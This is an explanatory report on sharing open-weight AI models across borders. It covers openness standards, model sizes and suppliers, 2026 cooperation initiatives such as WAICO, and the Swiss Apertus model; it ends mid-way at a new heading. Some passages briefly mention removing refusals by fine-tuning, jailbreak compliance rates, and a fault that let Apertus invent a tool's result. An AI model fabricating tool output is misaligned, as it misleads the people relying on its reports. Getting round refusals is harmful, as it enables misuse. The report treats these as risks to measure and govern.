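# Sharing open AI models across borders: how countries cooperate, what could go wrong, and how releases are governed

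## What is shared when model weights cross a border

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. Universities, companies and governments in many countries build on such models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Downloading an open-weight model costs close to nothing. Several international bodies now promote this kind of sharing, but it is controversial because criminals can download the weights too, and nobody can take them back afterwards. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so decisions to publish, adopt or restrict one usually involve trade and security policy as well as engineering.

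### Holding a copy and using a service

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts each weight up or down over trillions of fragments until the predictions are good. The resulting file contains no rules that a person could read. To run the model, a computer also needs the architecture (the plan of the layers) and a fairly short program that does the calculations. Developers nearly always publish both with the weights.

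Most people use AI models without ever handling the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the model runs on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore screen requests, keep logs, close an account or replace the model at short notice. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a machine with no internet connection, inspect its internal computations, retrain it and pass it on, all without the developer's cooperation.

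There are several steps between the extremes. The table adapts a scale from Bengio and colleagues; people usually call the first four rows "closed".

| What the developer provides | What a user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app | Type requests | Midjourney v7 |
| An API | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
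| Weights | Download, run and alter the model | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, code and data, with limits on use | Also study how the developer trained it | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, code and data, without limits | Also rebuild it, for any purpose | Olmo (Allen Institute for AI) |

### Why most "open-source" models are only open-weight

The term "open source" comes from software, where it has a settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that meaning, has extended it to AI in its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a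 skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, provided they describe its origin, selection, labelling and filtering.

White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, took a different route and graded releases by completeness. They list 17 components and sort them into three classes, each containing everything in the class below:

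- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling": also the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I, "Open Science": also the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper, and copies of the weights saved partway through training.

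A release does not qualify for a class if any component that class requires has a restrictive licence. On this reading, BLOOM does not count as open because its licence limits what people may do with it, even though an international group of researchers built it in the open.

The two standards differ on what must be released. A Class III release can omit the training code, so it can fall short of the Open Source AI Definition. Class I requires the datasets themselves, which the Definition does not. Two governments that agree to share "open" models without naming a standard may well mean different things.

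In practice, almost no prominent model meets the stricter standards. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases in September 2026 and found none that supplied the data information the Definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is typical. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, lists the size, collection and labelling of its training data as undisclosed. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence also requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot accurately calls K3 "open weight" and not "open source".

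Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a permissive licence that the Open Source Initiative approves for software, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that this does not make them open-source AI.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions competitive advantage and privacy as reasons for developers to hold back material. Competitive advantage is probably the stronger reason, because a rival with only the weights can use this model but cannot easily work out how to make the next one.

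The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters a lot to a scientist who wants to reproduce a result, but little to someone worried about misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model, and licence terms are hard to enforce abroad. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work despite a licence that forbade it. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights.

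### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time but can never take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. This view deserves some credence because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes leading open-weight models itself. Hosting platforms can delete the files, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers. A determined one, however, needs only a single surviving copy. Faults are also harder to fix in an open-weight model, because its developer can only post a corrected version and hope that people switch, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix the fault for everyone at once.

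After publication, the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, so it cannot watch for patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to a user. Even the download count, the crudest measure of use, is of little help. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that a company may download a model once and then serve a huge number of customers from its own copy, while automated testing systems download the same small model repeatedly.

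Finally, anyone can change the copy. The usual method is fine-tuning, further training on a small set of examples, which shifts the weights slightly but can change behaviour a great deal. Fine-tuning can teach a model a minority language or the format of a hospital's notes. It can also remove the model's refusals to help with harmful requests. Tse and colleagues report that even ordinary, harmless training sets can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Once one person has removed the safeguards, they can upload the altered version for everyone else. The largest models take expensive hardware and expertise to alter and run, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier (the strongest current models) to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Smaller models take less hardware and expertise, so more people could misuse them.

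### Distillation and training compute

A model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This requires only the outputs, so it works on closed models too, although their owners' terms of service usually prohibit it. In September 2026 three US security agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on data extracted from Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla called the claim "asserted, and unshown". If distillation on that scale works, some of a model's capability can leave a country as text while its weights stay there.

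Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights active for each fragment of text by the number of fragments, and then by six. With 100 billion active weights and 20 trillion fragments:

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Lawmakers like this number because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and it is probably becoming less reliable, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

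### How weights travel

Model weights most often cross borders through public downloads. Developers upload the files to a hosting platform, usually the American Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, and anyone with an internet connection can download them.

Cloud companies provide another route. A provider in one country downloads the weights, loads them onto its own machines and sells access. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs developers' requests to hundreds of models. If a German firm uses K3 through an American provider, the weights have gone from China to the United States, and the firm's data leaves Germany.

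A developer can also give the files privately to a chosen partner or outside tester, over a secure connection or on a disk. Thieves could steal the files by the same means, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights. Countries differ on whether the law treats any of these transfers as an export.

The files are smaller than people tend to expect. Their size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. For a model with 2 trillion weights:

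- at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, a common precision for training: 4 terabytes
- at 8 bits each: 2 terabytes
- at 4 bits each, a compressed form: 1 terabyte

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, which should take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes because the format stores extra scaling numbers and parts of a model usually stay at higher precision. At the same ratio, a 2-trillion-weight model would take up about 1.1 terabytes. That fits on a portable disk and takes about two and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

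Running such a model is much harder than moving it. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one fragment of text, which saves a lot of arithmetic but very little memory, because the selection changes with each fragment and all the weights have to be available. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from a project that makes free software for running models, the easiest setup is eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Each chip holds 288 gigabytes, so eight hold 2.3 terabytes. Our 2-trillion-weight model would fill about half of that, leaving the rest for working data.

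Older chips can run K3 if necessary. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran it on 32 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which rent for $64 an hour in total, or roughly $46,000 a month. Serving many users at once takes more chips, and Mozilla suggests using 64 or more. Mozilla concluded that K3 is open, but that most people who hold a copy cannot run it.

Most downloads, however, are of far smaller models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three quarters of all downloads. At 4 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a decent laptop.

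### Who supplies open models

The main source of open models has moved twice in three years. Lambert and Brand describe an early European period, due entirely to the French company Mistral, and then an American one due to Meta's Llama 3. Llama was still the best-known open family in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well on a number of tests as o1, the closed model OpenAI had announced four months earlier.

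The shift began before R1 made it visible. In December 2024, DeepSeek's previous release, V3, had already put the best Chinese open model ahead of the best American one on Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. R1 then led other Chinese companies to release their models openly. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* describes how Baidu and Moonshot, which had mostly kept their models closed, turned to open release over the following months.

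By Lambert and Brand's count, total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025, and by March 2026 stood at 1.15 billion against 723 million. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) gives a lower Chinese share, 41% of a year's downloads. The two figures are compatible because the Hugging Face report counts every kind of model on the platform, including many from individuals. Among research papers that used a single model family, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use.

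Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of those 1.15 billion Chinese model downloads, mostly because Alibaba publishes good models in many small sizes. The field is more mixed among large models. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super attracted roughly 17 to 20 times as many downloads as expected for models of their size.

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December it scored 337 on an index, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, according to a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. That puts it some months behind. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Moonshot's models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash as the most capable. The main American alternatives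 are Amazon's Ergo, Thinking Machines' Inkling and NVIDIA's Nemotron.

None of these companies has promised to keep publishing. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. It notes that Meta kept its newer Muse Spark model closed, that Moonshot tightened its licence between K2 and K3, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest Qwen 3.8 model while releasing a small one freely. A country that depends on imported weights can keep the versions it has already downloaded, but it has no right to later ones.

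## How governments have agreed to cooperate

Between May and November 2026, six initiatives for sharing AI more openly came out of international meetings. China proposed or hosted five of them, and the G7 produced the other. Only the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty. The rest (a Chinese national plan, a proposal by Xi Jinping and three declarations) create no legal duties between states.

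### WAICO, a treaty organisation that has yet to open

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, but the United States has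 not joined.

As of early November, WAICO was not yet operating. Yicai's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026) reports that on 3 November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said China was still working to turn it into a functioning body. Three days later China's legislature approved the treaty in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), which made China the first country to ratify it, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). A signature normally shows only that a government intends to join. A treaty of this kind binds a state after that state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. The 38 founding members had signed, but most still had to complete their domestic procedures.

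SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes WAICO as having a Council that takes decisions and can admit observers, and a Secretariat that carries out those decisions. The foreign ministry's accounts of the signing and the ratification do not mention a budget, staff numbers or a head of the Secretariat.

Members would probably have very few obligations to each other on open models. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the purposes in Article 2 of the agreement include making AI available to all and expanding international cooperation. RCC lists the three main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting an open-source ecosystem. These are tasks for the organisation, and supporting an ecosystem does not oblige Moonshot or Alibaba to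 publish their next model, or any member government to make them do so.

The agreement's aims on safety are similarly broad. The foreign ministry's summary refers to AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and RCC's mentions safe, ethical and trustworthy products. Neither summary describes a test that a model must pass. Of the three functions, harmonising standards looks most likely to lead to one. If the Council agreed on a common way to test open-weight models before release, a small country could use the results without building its own laboratory. An expert quoted by CEIAS, a European research institute that studies Asia, says WAICO could make the global supply of AI safer if it led developers of Chinese and other models to test more rigorously. That depends on decisions by the Council, which is still very new.

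WAICO's place among existing bodies is also uncertain. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. SESEC compares it with the Global Partnership on AI, an older initiative linked to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. It describes WAICO as a counterpart oriented towards developing countries. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. His support helps WAICO's standing, but WAICO is an independent organisation, not a UN agency.

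### China's action plan

The day after the signing, the National Development and Reform Commission and other Chinese ministries published an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. The plan does not mention WAICO, though Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". The Chinese text, in Beijing News' *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* (2026), is short, with a paragraph on each of eight areas: data, computing power, open source, applications, training people, standards, safety, and ethics.

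The third paragraph deals with open models. The ministries want to:

- encourage countries to build an international open-source AI community together
- promote the sharing of general-purpose large models, basic algorithms and software tools
- draw up, jointly with other countries, a compliance system and safety rules for open source
- support countries that adapt open-source models to local needs

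Putting the community and the rules in the same paragraph makes sense. Safety rules for open models have most of their effect before release, and a community that includes the main developers is better placed to write rules those developers will follow.

But the paragraph omits almost everything a developer would need to know. It does not define "open source", so it could cover an open-weight release that withholds all the training data. It also does not specify who drafts the rules, whether they apply before or after publication, or what happens to a company that ignores them. Even the subject of the rules is unclear, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The rules might require developers to check that a model will not help someone make a weapon, or they might address the separate problem of malicious code hidden in software libraries.

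The seventh paragraph, on safety cooperation, is a bit more specific. It proposes sharing information on cyber threats, cooperating in emergencies, preventing the misuse of AI, and researching how to make models safer and easier to interpret. Sharing threat information is the most practical item, since national computer emergency teams already do this for ordinary software. The paragraph does not connect these proposals to open models. If a criminal group were using an altered copy of an open-weight model, a warning could help other countries defend themselves, but it would not let anyone switch the copy off.

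The plan contains no budget, deadlines or division of work among the ministries. Its one advantage over a declaration is that the ministries behind the plan can act without waiting for anyone else. They can fund computing centres, invite foreign researchers or put pressure on Chinese companies, whatever happens to WAICO.

In his speech at the same conference, Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries over five years, according to HK01's *《人工智能合作發展行動計劃》發布 推動人工智能賦能可持續發展* (2026). If a hundred countries shared the places equally, each would get about ten a year. Ten trained officials could help a small ministry choose and test a model, but they would not be enough to staff a national laboratory.

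Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's third paragraph, because a developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control over them. Joint safety rules are presumably meant to address this conflict, so their vagueness is more of a problem.

### The G7, APEC, BRICS and Wuzhen

The G7 published its "Vision on AI openness" on 29 May 2026, before any of the Chinese initiatives. "Openness" is an even less precise term than "open source". The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The group has no permanent secretariat, and the country that holds the chair each year organises the work. The vision is a political commitment, and each government decides whether to carry it out through its own laws and spending.

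APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, is the only one of these groups that includes both the United States and China. Its ministers issued a statement in Chengdu on 23 July 2026 that includes the phrase "strong security assurance". APEC works by consensus, and its commitments are voluntary. Its small secretariat in Singapore supports meetings and projects but cannot inspect a model or penalise a member.

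Both sides can probably accept the phrase because it is compatible with different policies. To an engineer, assurance means evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. For an open-weight model, the requirement might be that the files contain no hidden malicious code, that the model refuses dangerous requests, or that it still refuses them after fine-tuning. A model could easily meet the first requirement and fail the third. The evidence could come from the developer, the importing government or an independent laboratory. Before applying the phrase, a regulator would have to decide what the requirement is and who should provide the evidence.

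In September 2026 Xi took an open-source AI proposal to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so one leader's proposal commits the other members only if they adopt it, and even then only politically. The members set up the New Development Bank, which lends for infrastructure and could in principle finance shared computing centres, but the bank would have to decide that separately.

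The Wuzhen initiative of 4 November 2026 has 18 points on open AI. Wuzhen, a town in eastern China, hosts the annual World Internet Conference, which companies and academics attend alongside officials. In Chinese official usage, an initiative (*changyi*) is an appeal that others may endorse. This format has an advantage for open models because the companies that publish weights can sign up directly, which they cannot do with a treaty between states. But a company can also drop out without breaking any agreement.

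| Initiative | Who takes part | Staff behind it | Legal force | What it needs in order to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 vision (29 May) | Seven rich democracies and the EU | None of its own; the chair rotates | Political commitment | National laws or funding |
| WAICO (16 July) | 38 founding members by November | Secretariat planned | Treaty, binding on states that ratify once in force | Ratifications, money and a working Secretariat |
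| Action Plan (17 July) | Chinese ministries, with willing partners | The ministries' own | Chinese policy; binds no other state | Funded projects and drafted rules |
| APEC statement (23 July) | 21 economies, including China and the US | Small secretariat in Singapore | Voluntary | A shared definition of "security assurance" |
| BRICS proposal (September) | Xi, addressing the other members | None of its own; the chair rotates | None | Agreement by the other members |
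| Wuzhen initiative (4 November) | Supporters of its 18 points | Whatever supporters provide | Voluntary | Developers willing to follow it |

The Chinese ministries can therefore act now, and WAICO may be able to act later. The other four can influence what governments and companies do, particularly if officials start to copy the same wording into contracts and laws. But if a university wants to share a model with a partner abroad next month, none of the four has an office that could approve the release, test the model or pay for the computers.

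### A public good, or a way to build dependence?

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an "international public good", and Chinese experts repeated the phrase when the 2026 plan followed. Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, told Global Times (2026) that the focus was providing computing services to developing countries. Zhou Mi, another Chinese researcher, said the aim was for technology to benefit humanity and not be driven by commercial interests alone.

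Economists use the term "public good" more narrowly, for something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that the supplier cannot easily stop anyone from using. Published weights fit this definition fairly well. A Kenyan hospital that downloads Qwen does not use any of it up, and Alibaba has no practical way to take the copy back. Supporters can also point to how widely people already download Chinese models, and they have political backing from outside China. Guterres said in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading international institution.

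Critics think that China is buying influence. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told CEIAS that China intends to dominate the next phase of AI. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives the most detailed version of the argument, and it has several parts:

- **Hardware.** A country that adopts Chinese models also ties itself to the architecture and hardware they require.
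- **Standards.** In earlier technological revolutions, such as railways and electricity, the long-term winners were those whose standards prevailed. Each country that builds tools around a Chinese model helps to spread Chinese standards.
- **Free research.** Foreign users who test and improve the models do unpaid development work for the companies that made them.
- **Cost.** China lacks the computing power to serve the whole world from its own data centres. Publishing the weights leaves users to pay for the machines.

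The hardware argument is currently weak because the recommended setups for Kimi K3 use American chips. The point about cost is correct. The machines needed to run K3 are expensive, which makes the gift less generous than it sounds. But buying your own computers also makes you independent of the supplier, so it is odd to count that expense as evidence of dependence.

Standards are a more serious concern, because the action plan has a whole paragraph on them and WAICO's functions include harmonising them. Switching away from a Chinese model is still easy for a simple application. It becomes harder once a government has fine-tuned the model on its own records, trained its staff on it and written its purchasing rules around how it works. Shared standards could make switching easier if they let models from different countries work with the same tools, but a standard that only Chinese products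 meet would make it harder. How WAICO drafts its standards will therefore matter more than whether it has them.

Developing countries are most likely to become dependent on China for things it supplies continuously. The action plan offers them computing services as well as models, and a supplier can cut off access to a data centre but not to a file they have already downloaded. It can also stop offering training courses or releasing new versions of a model. The models China has already published are therefore a public good, but a country that plans around future ones is taking a risk. It can reduce that risk fairly cheaply by keeping its own copies of the published models, running them on machines it controls and testing a second model from another country.

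### The American alternative

American companies publish open-weight models too, but the US government's main programme abroad promotes complete systems. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of a "full stack" of American AI, meaning chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications. Participants in this AI Exports Program can get government help with finance, advocacy and export licences. By July 2026, 78 companies had applied. Zweifel-Keegan cites a Politico report that the results were below expectations because many large AI companies doubted that these incentives would increase foreign sales much.

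A full package includes maintenance, and a ministry with few engineers may prefer a working service to a terabyte of weights. If the model stays on its developer's servers, the developer also keeps control of it, which makes the package safer in some respects than an open-weight release. But the buyer has to trust both the supplier and the supplier's government. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, then reversed the order. Executives told Politico that the episode could undermine the export programme's whole sales pitch. The episode is also probably the best evidence for China's side of the argument, because no government could have cut off access to weights that people had already downloaded.

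The United States leads a separate initiative, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of semiconductors and critical minerals. It deals mainly with the materials and factories behind AI, although it is sometimes treated as the American equivalent of WAICO. Its projects include the "Pax Pass", which speeds related shipments through the Panama Canal, and a manufacturing hub under construction in the Philippines.

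Zweifel-Keegan counted 24 signatory countries in July 2026. Other published counts differ, in part because membership has grown since the launch in December 2025 and because several governments took part in the launch without signing the declaration. A count is therefore only useful if it comes with a date and separates signatories from other participants.

Zweifel-Keegan also suggests that WAICO was a response to Pax Silica. Li proposed WAICO about five months before Pax Silica began, however, so it is doubtful that the idea originated as a response. Trump signed the order creating the export programme on 23 July 2025, three days before Li's proposal, but that gap is probably too short for one to have caused the other. More likely, both governments had already concluded that other countries' use of their AI would become an important source of influence.

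## Building and running open models jointly

Universities and public computing centres already build AI models together across borders, without waiting for WAICO to open. Some train a model from scratch, but more often they download another developer's published weights and train them further on local data, which costs far less. Either way, the partners have to agree on who pays, whose computers to use, who owns the result, how to license it and who is responsible for its safety.

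### Apertus, a public model from Switzerland

Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus (Latin for "open") with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion fragments of text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

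Swiss public funding covers most of this, largely in the form of computer time. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS has invested more than 10 million GPU-hours on its Alps supercomputer (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Funding also comes from the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, and from private partners, mainly the telecoms company Swisscom. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions 20 million Swiss francs from the federal universities and institutes, though that money supports a wider research programme.

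The main training run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, Hyperstack's rental price for an H100 chip, that would cost roughly $12 million, not counting failed runs, experiments and salaries.

Public supercomputers have other users, however. The makers released an updated version, Apertus 1.5, in July 2026. For two weeks in the middle of the project, someone else needed the whole machine, so training continued only at night and at weekends (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The makers also stopped training the 70-billion-weight model before it had worked through all the new image and audio data, which is one reason it does worse than the 8-billion-weight model on several image tests.

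The Apertus weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable and lets anyone use, change and sell them, so it hardly matters to users who owns the model. The makers still control the name, the official download page and the next version. To download from that page, people must accept an acceptable-use policy and share their username and email address. The makers can then contact users, but these conditions will not stop a determined criminal, because the licence lets anyone post a copy elsewhere. The policy is also hard to reconcile with the Open Source AI Definition, which requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

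In other respects Apertus is far more open than most models. Besides the final weights, the team publishes:

- copies of the weights from partway through training
- a list of every training dataset, with its version and licence
- the code for preparing the data, training the model and testing it
- the fine-tuning data, including the pairs of better and worse answers that taught the model which to prefer
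- a charter of the principles it should follow
- a summary of the training data in the format that EU rules prescribe

A hospital that disagrees with a principle in the charter can see how the makers trained the model to follow it, and can train the model to follow a different one. But the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the general section of the data summary only 48 out of 100 for clarity.

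The team was also unusually strict about data. It excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies that others had collected earlier. It removed personal information and used a training method that skips some fragments of text when calculating the model's errors, to keep the model from learning to recite whole passages.

Anyone can ask the makers of Apertus to delete personal data, but they cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. In the model's official description, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI therefore promises new weights at least twice a year and advises users to switch to them. A deletion takes effect only for users who follow that advice.

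### Who runs Apertus for the public

Most people will never run a 70-billion-weight model themselves. They could use the first version through Swisscom in Switzerland or, elsewhere, through Public AI, the official international provider, which offers public models through a website and API. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes the preparations for the launch. Public AI allocated 115,000 GPU-hours for the first month, equivalent to 160 chips running non-stop, across 20 clusters in at least five countries. The chips came from cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Exoscale and Cudo Compute) and public bodies (CSCS, AI Singapore and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure).

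A user's message first goes to Public AI's software, which checks usage limits and applies safety filters. The software then passes the message to a cluster with spare capacity, which may be in Zurich, in Austria or at the Jülich research centre in Germany. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that three groups of eight chips in Zurich needed about $124,000 in credits for three months, or roughly $2.40 per chip per hour. The planners hoped to serve about 2,500 people at once. The filters added 5 to 8% to the response time.

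Amazon, an American company, served a model meant to make Switzerland less dependent on foreign suppliers, but Public AI could send the same traffic to Austria or Germany, which would be impossible with a closed model. Funding is a bigger weakness, because the service began on time-limited credits. The Zurich credits lasted longer than planned, and at the end of November 2025 Public AI began adding cheaper Intel processors for models of around 8 billion weights. It now runs the smaller Apertus on them alongside other public models, such as Spain's ALIA.

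Providers can also introduce faults. A month before the release of version 1.5, about 50 engineers from 15 organisations tried out the weights. One company, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault to a wrong setting that let the model invent a software tool's result instead of waiting for the real one. Xu and colleagues later measured six deployments of the 70-billion-weight model and found that replies of the same length took between 1.9 and 4.3 seconds. They could not compare the answers' quality, so users cannot be sure that Apertus performs equally well with different providers.

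### Who answers for its safety

Responsibility for safety is split between the model's makers and whoever runs it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to make the model resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so they left this protection to the filters that providers add. Public AI has such filters, but the download does not include one, so a company that runs its own copy has to supply its own. The Apache 2.0 license disclaims nearly all of the makers' liability.

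The developers do take responsibility for the decision to release. For version 1.5, they removed each candidate model's refusals and checked how useful it would then be for building weapons or abusing children. They also gave these altered versions to outside testers. A single danger that was both serious and likely was enough to block the release.

The released 8-billion-weight Apertus model complied with 1.3% of plain harmful requests but with 31.5% of jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main protection against deliberate misuse is the model's limited ability. If Apertus catches up with stronger models, it will lose this protection, so testing before each release will matter more.

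### How far behind it is

The table gives Xu and colleagues' scores, in per cent, for Apertus and four other open models. EuroLLM is European and OLMo is American, and both come with their data and code. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 are only open-weight. All five models answered without a separate reasoning step.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | EuroLLM (22B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
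|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 49.1 | 66.0 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 43.2 | 79.6 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 66.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
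| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Apertus follows instructions about as well as the others, but it is far behind Qwen and Gemma on science questions, where guessing would score 25%. Gemma even does better on questions about Switzerland, though it has fewer than half as many weights as Apertus. These models are small by the standards of late 2026. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus model.

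The strict data rules may explain part of the gap, but openness alone does not explain it, because OLMo is also fully open and does better in science, mathematics and programming.

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in a statement from CSCS (2026) that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. Its users mostly have modest needs. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with it, and Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, searches transcripts of the cantonal parliament. Both value that they can run the model themselves, but they could do that with Gemma too. The case for Apertus over a stronger open-weight model has to rest on its documented data, which Bajour's editor mentions, and on the expertise its makers gain.

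### An agreement with Stanford, but no model yet

In January 2026, ETH Zurich and EPFL signed a memorandum of understanding with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the partners will "explore" building open-source models that handle several kinds of data, along with common tests, staff exchanges and shared computing. The announcement gives no budget or deadline, names no model, and does not specify whose computers would train the models.

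Memoranda like this are normally statements of intent, so that is not surprising. But the Apertus 1.5 report, from October, lists contributors from eight institutions, all Swiss. A joint model would need a second agreement on the five points at the start of this section. Computing is probably the hardest of these, since a promise to share it has little effect until someone reserves the chips.

### OpenEuroLLM and its European rivals

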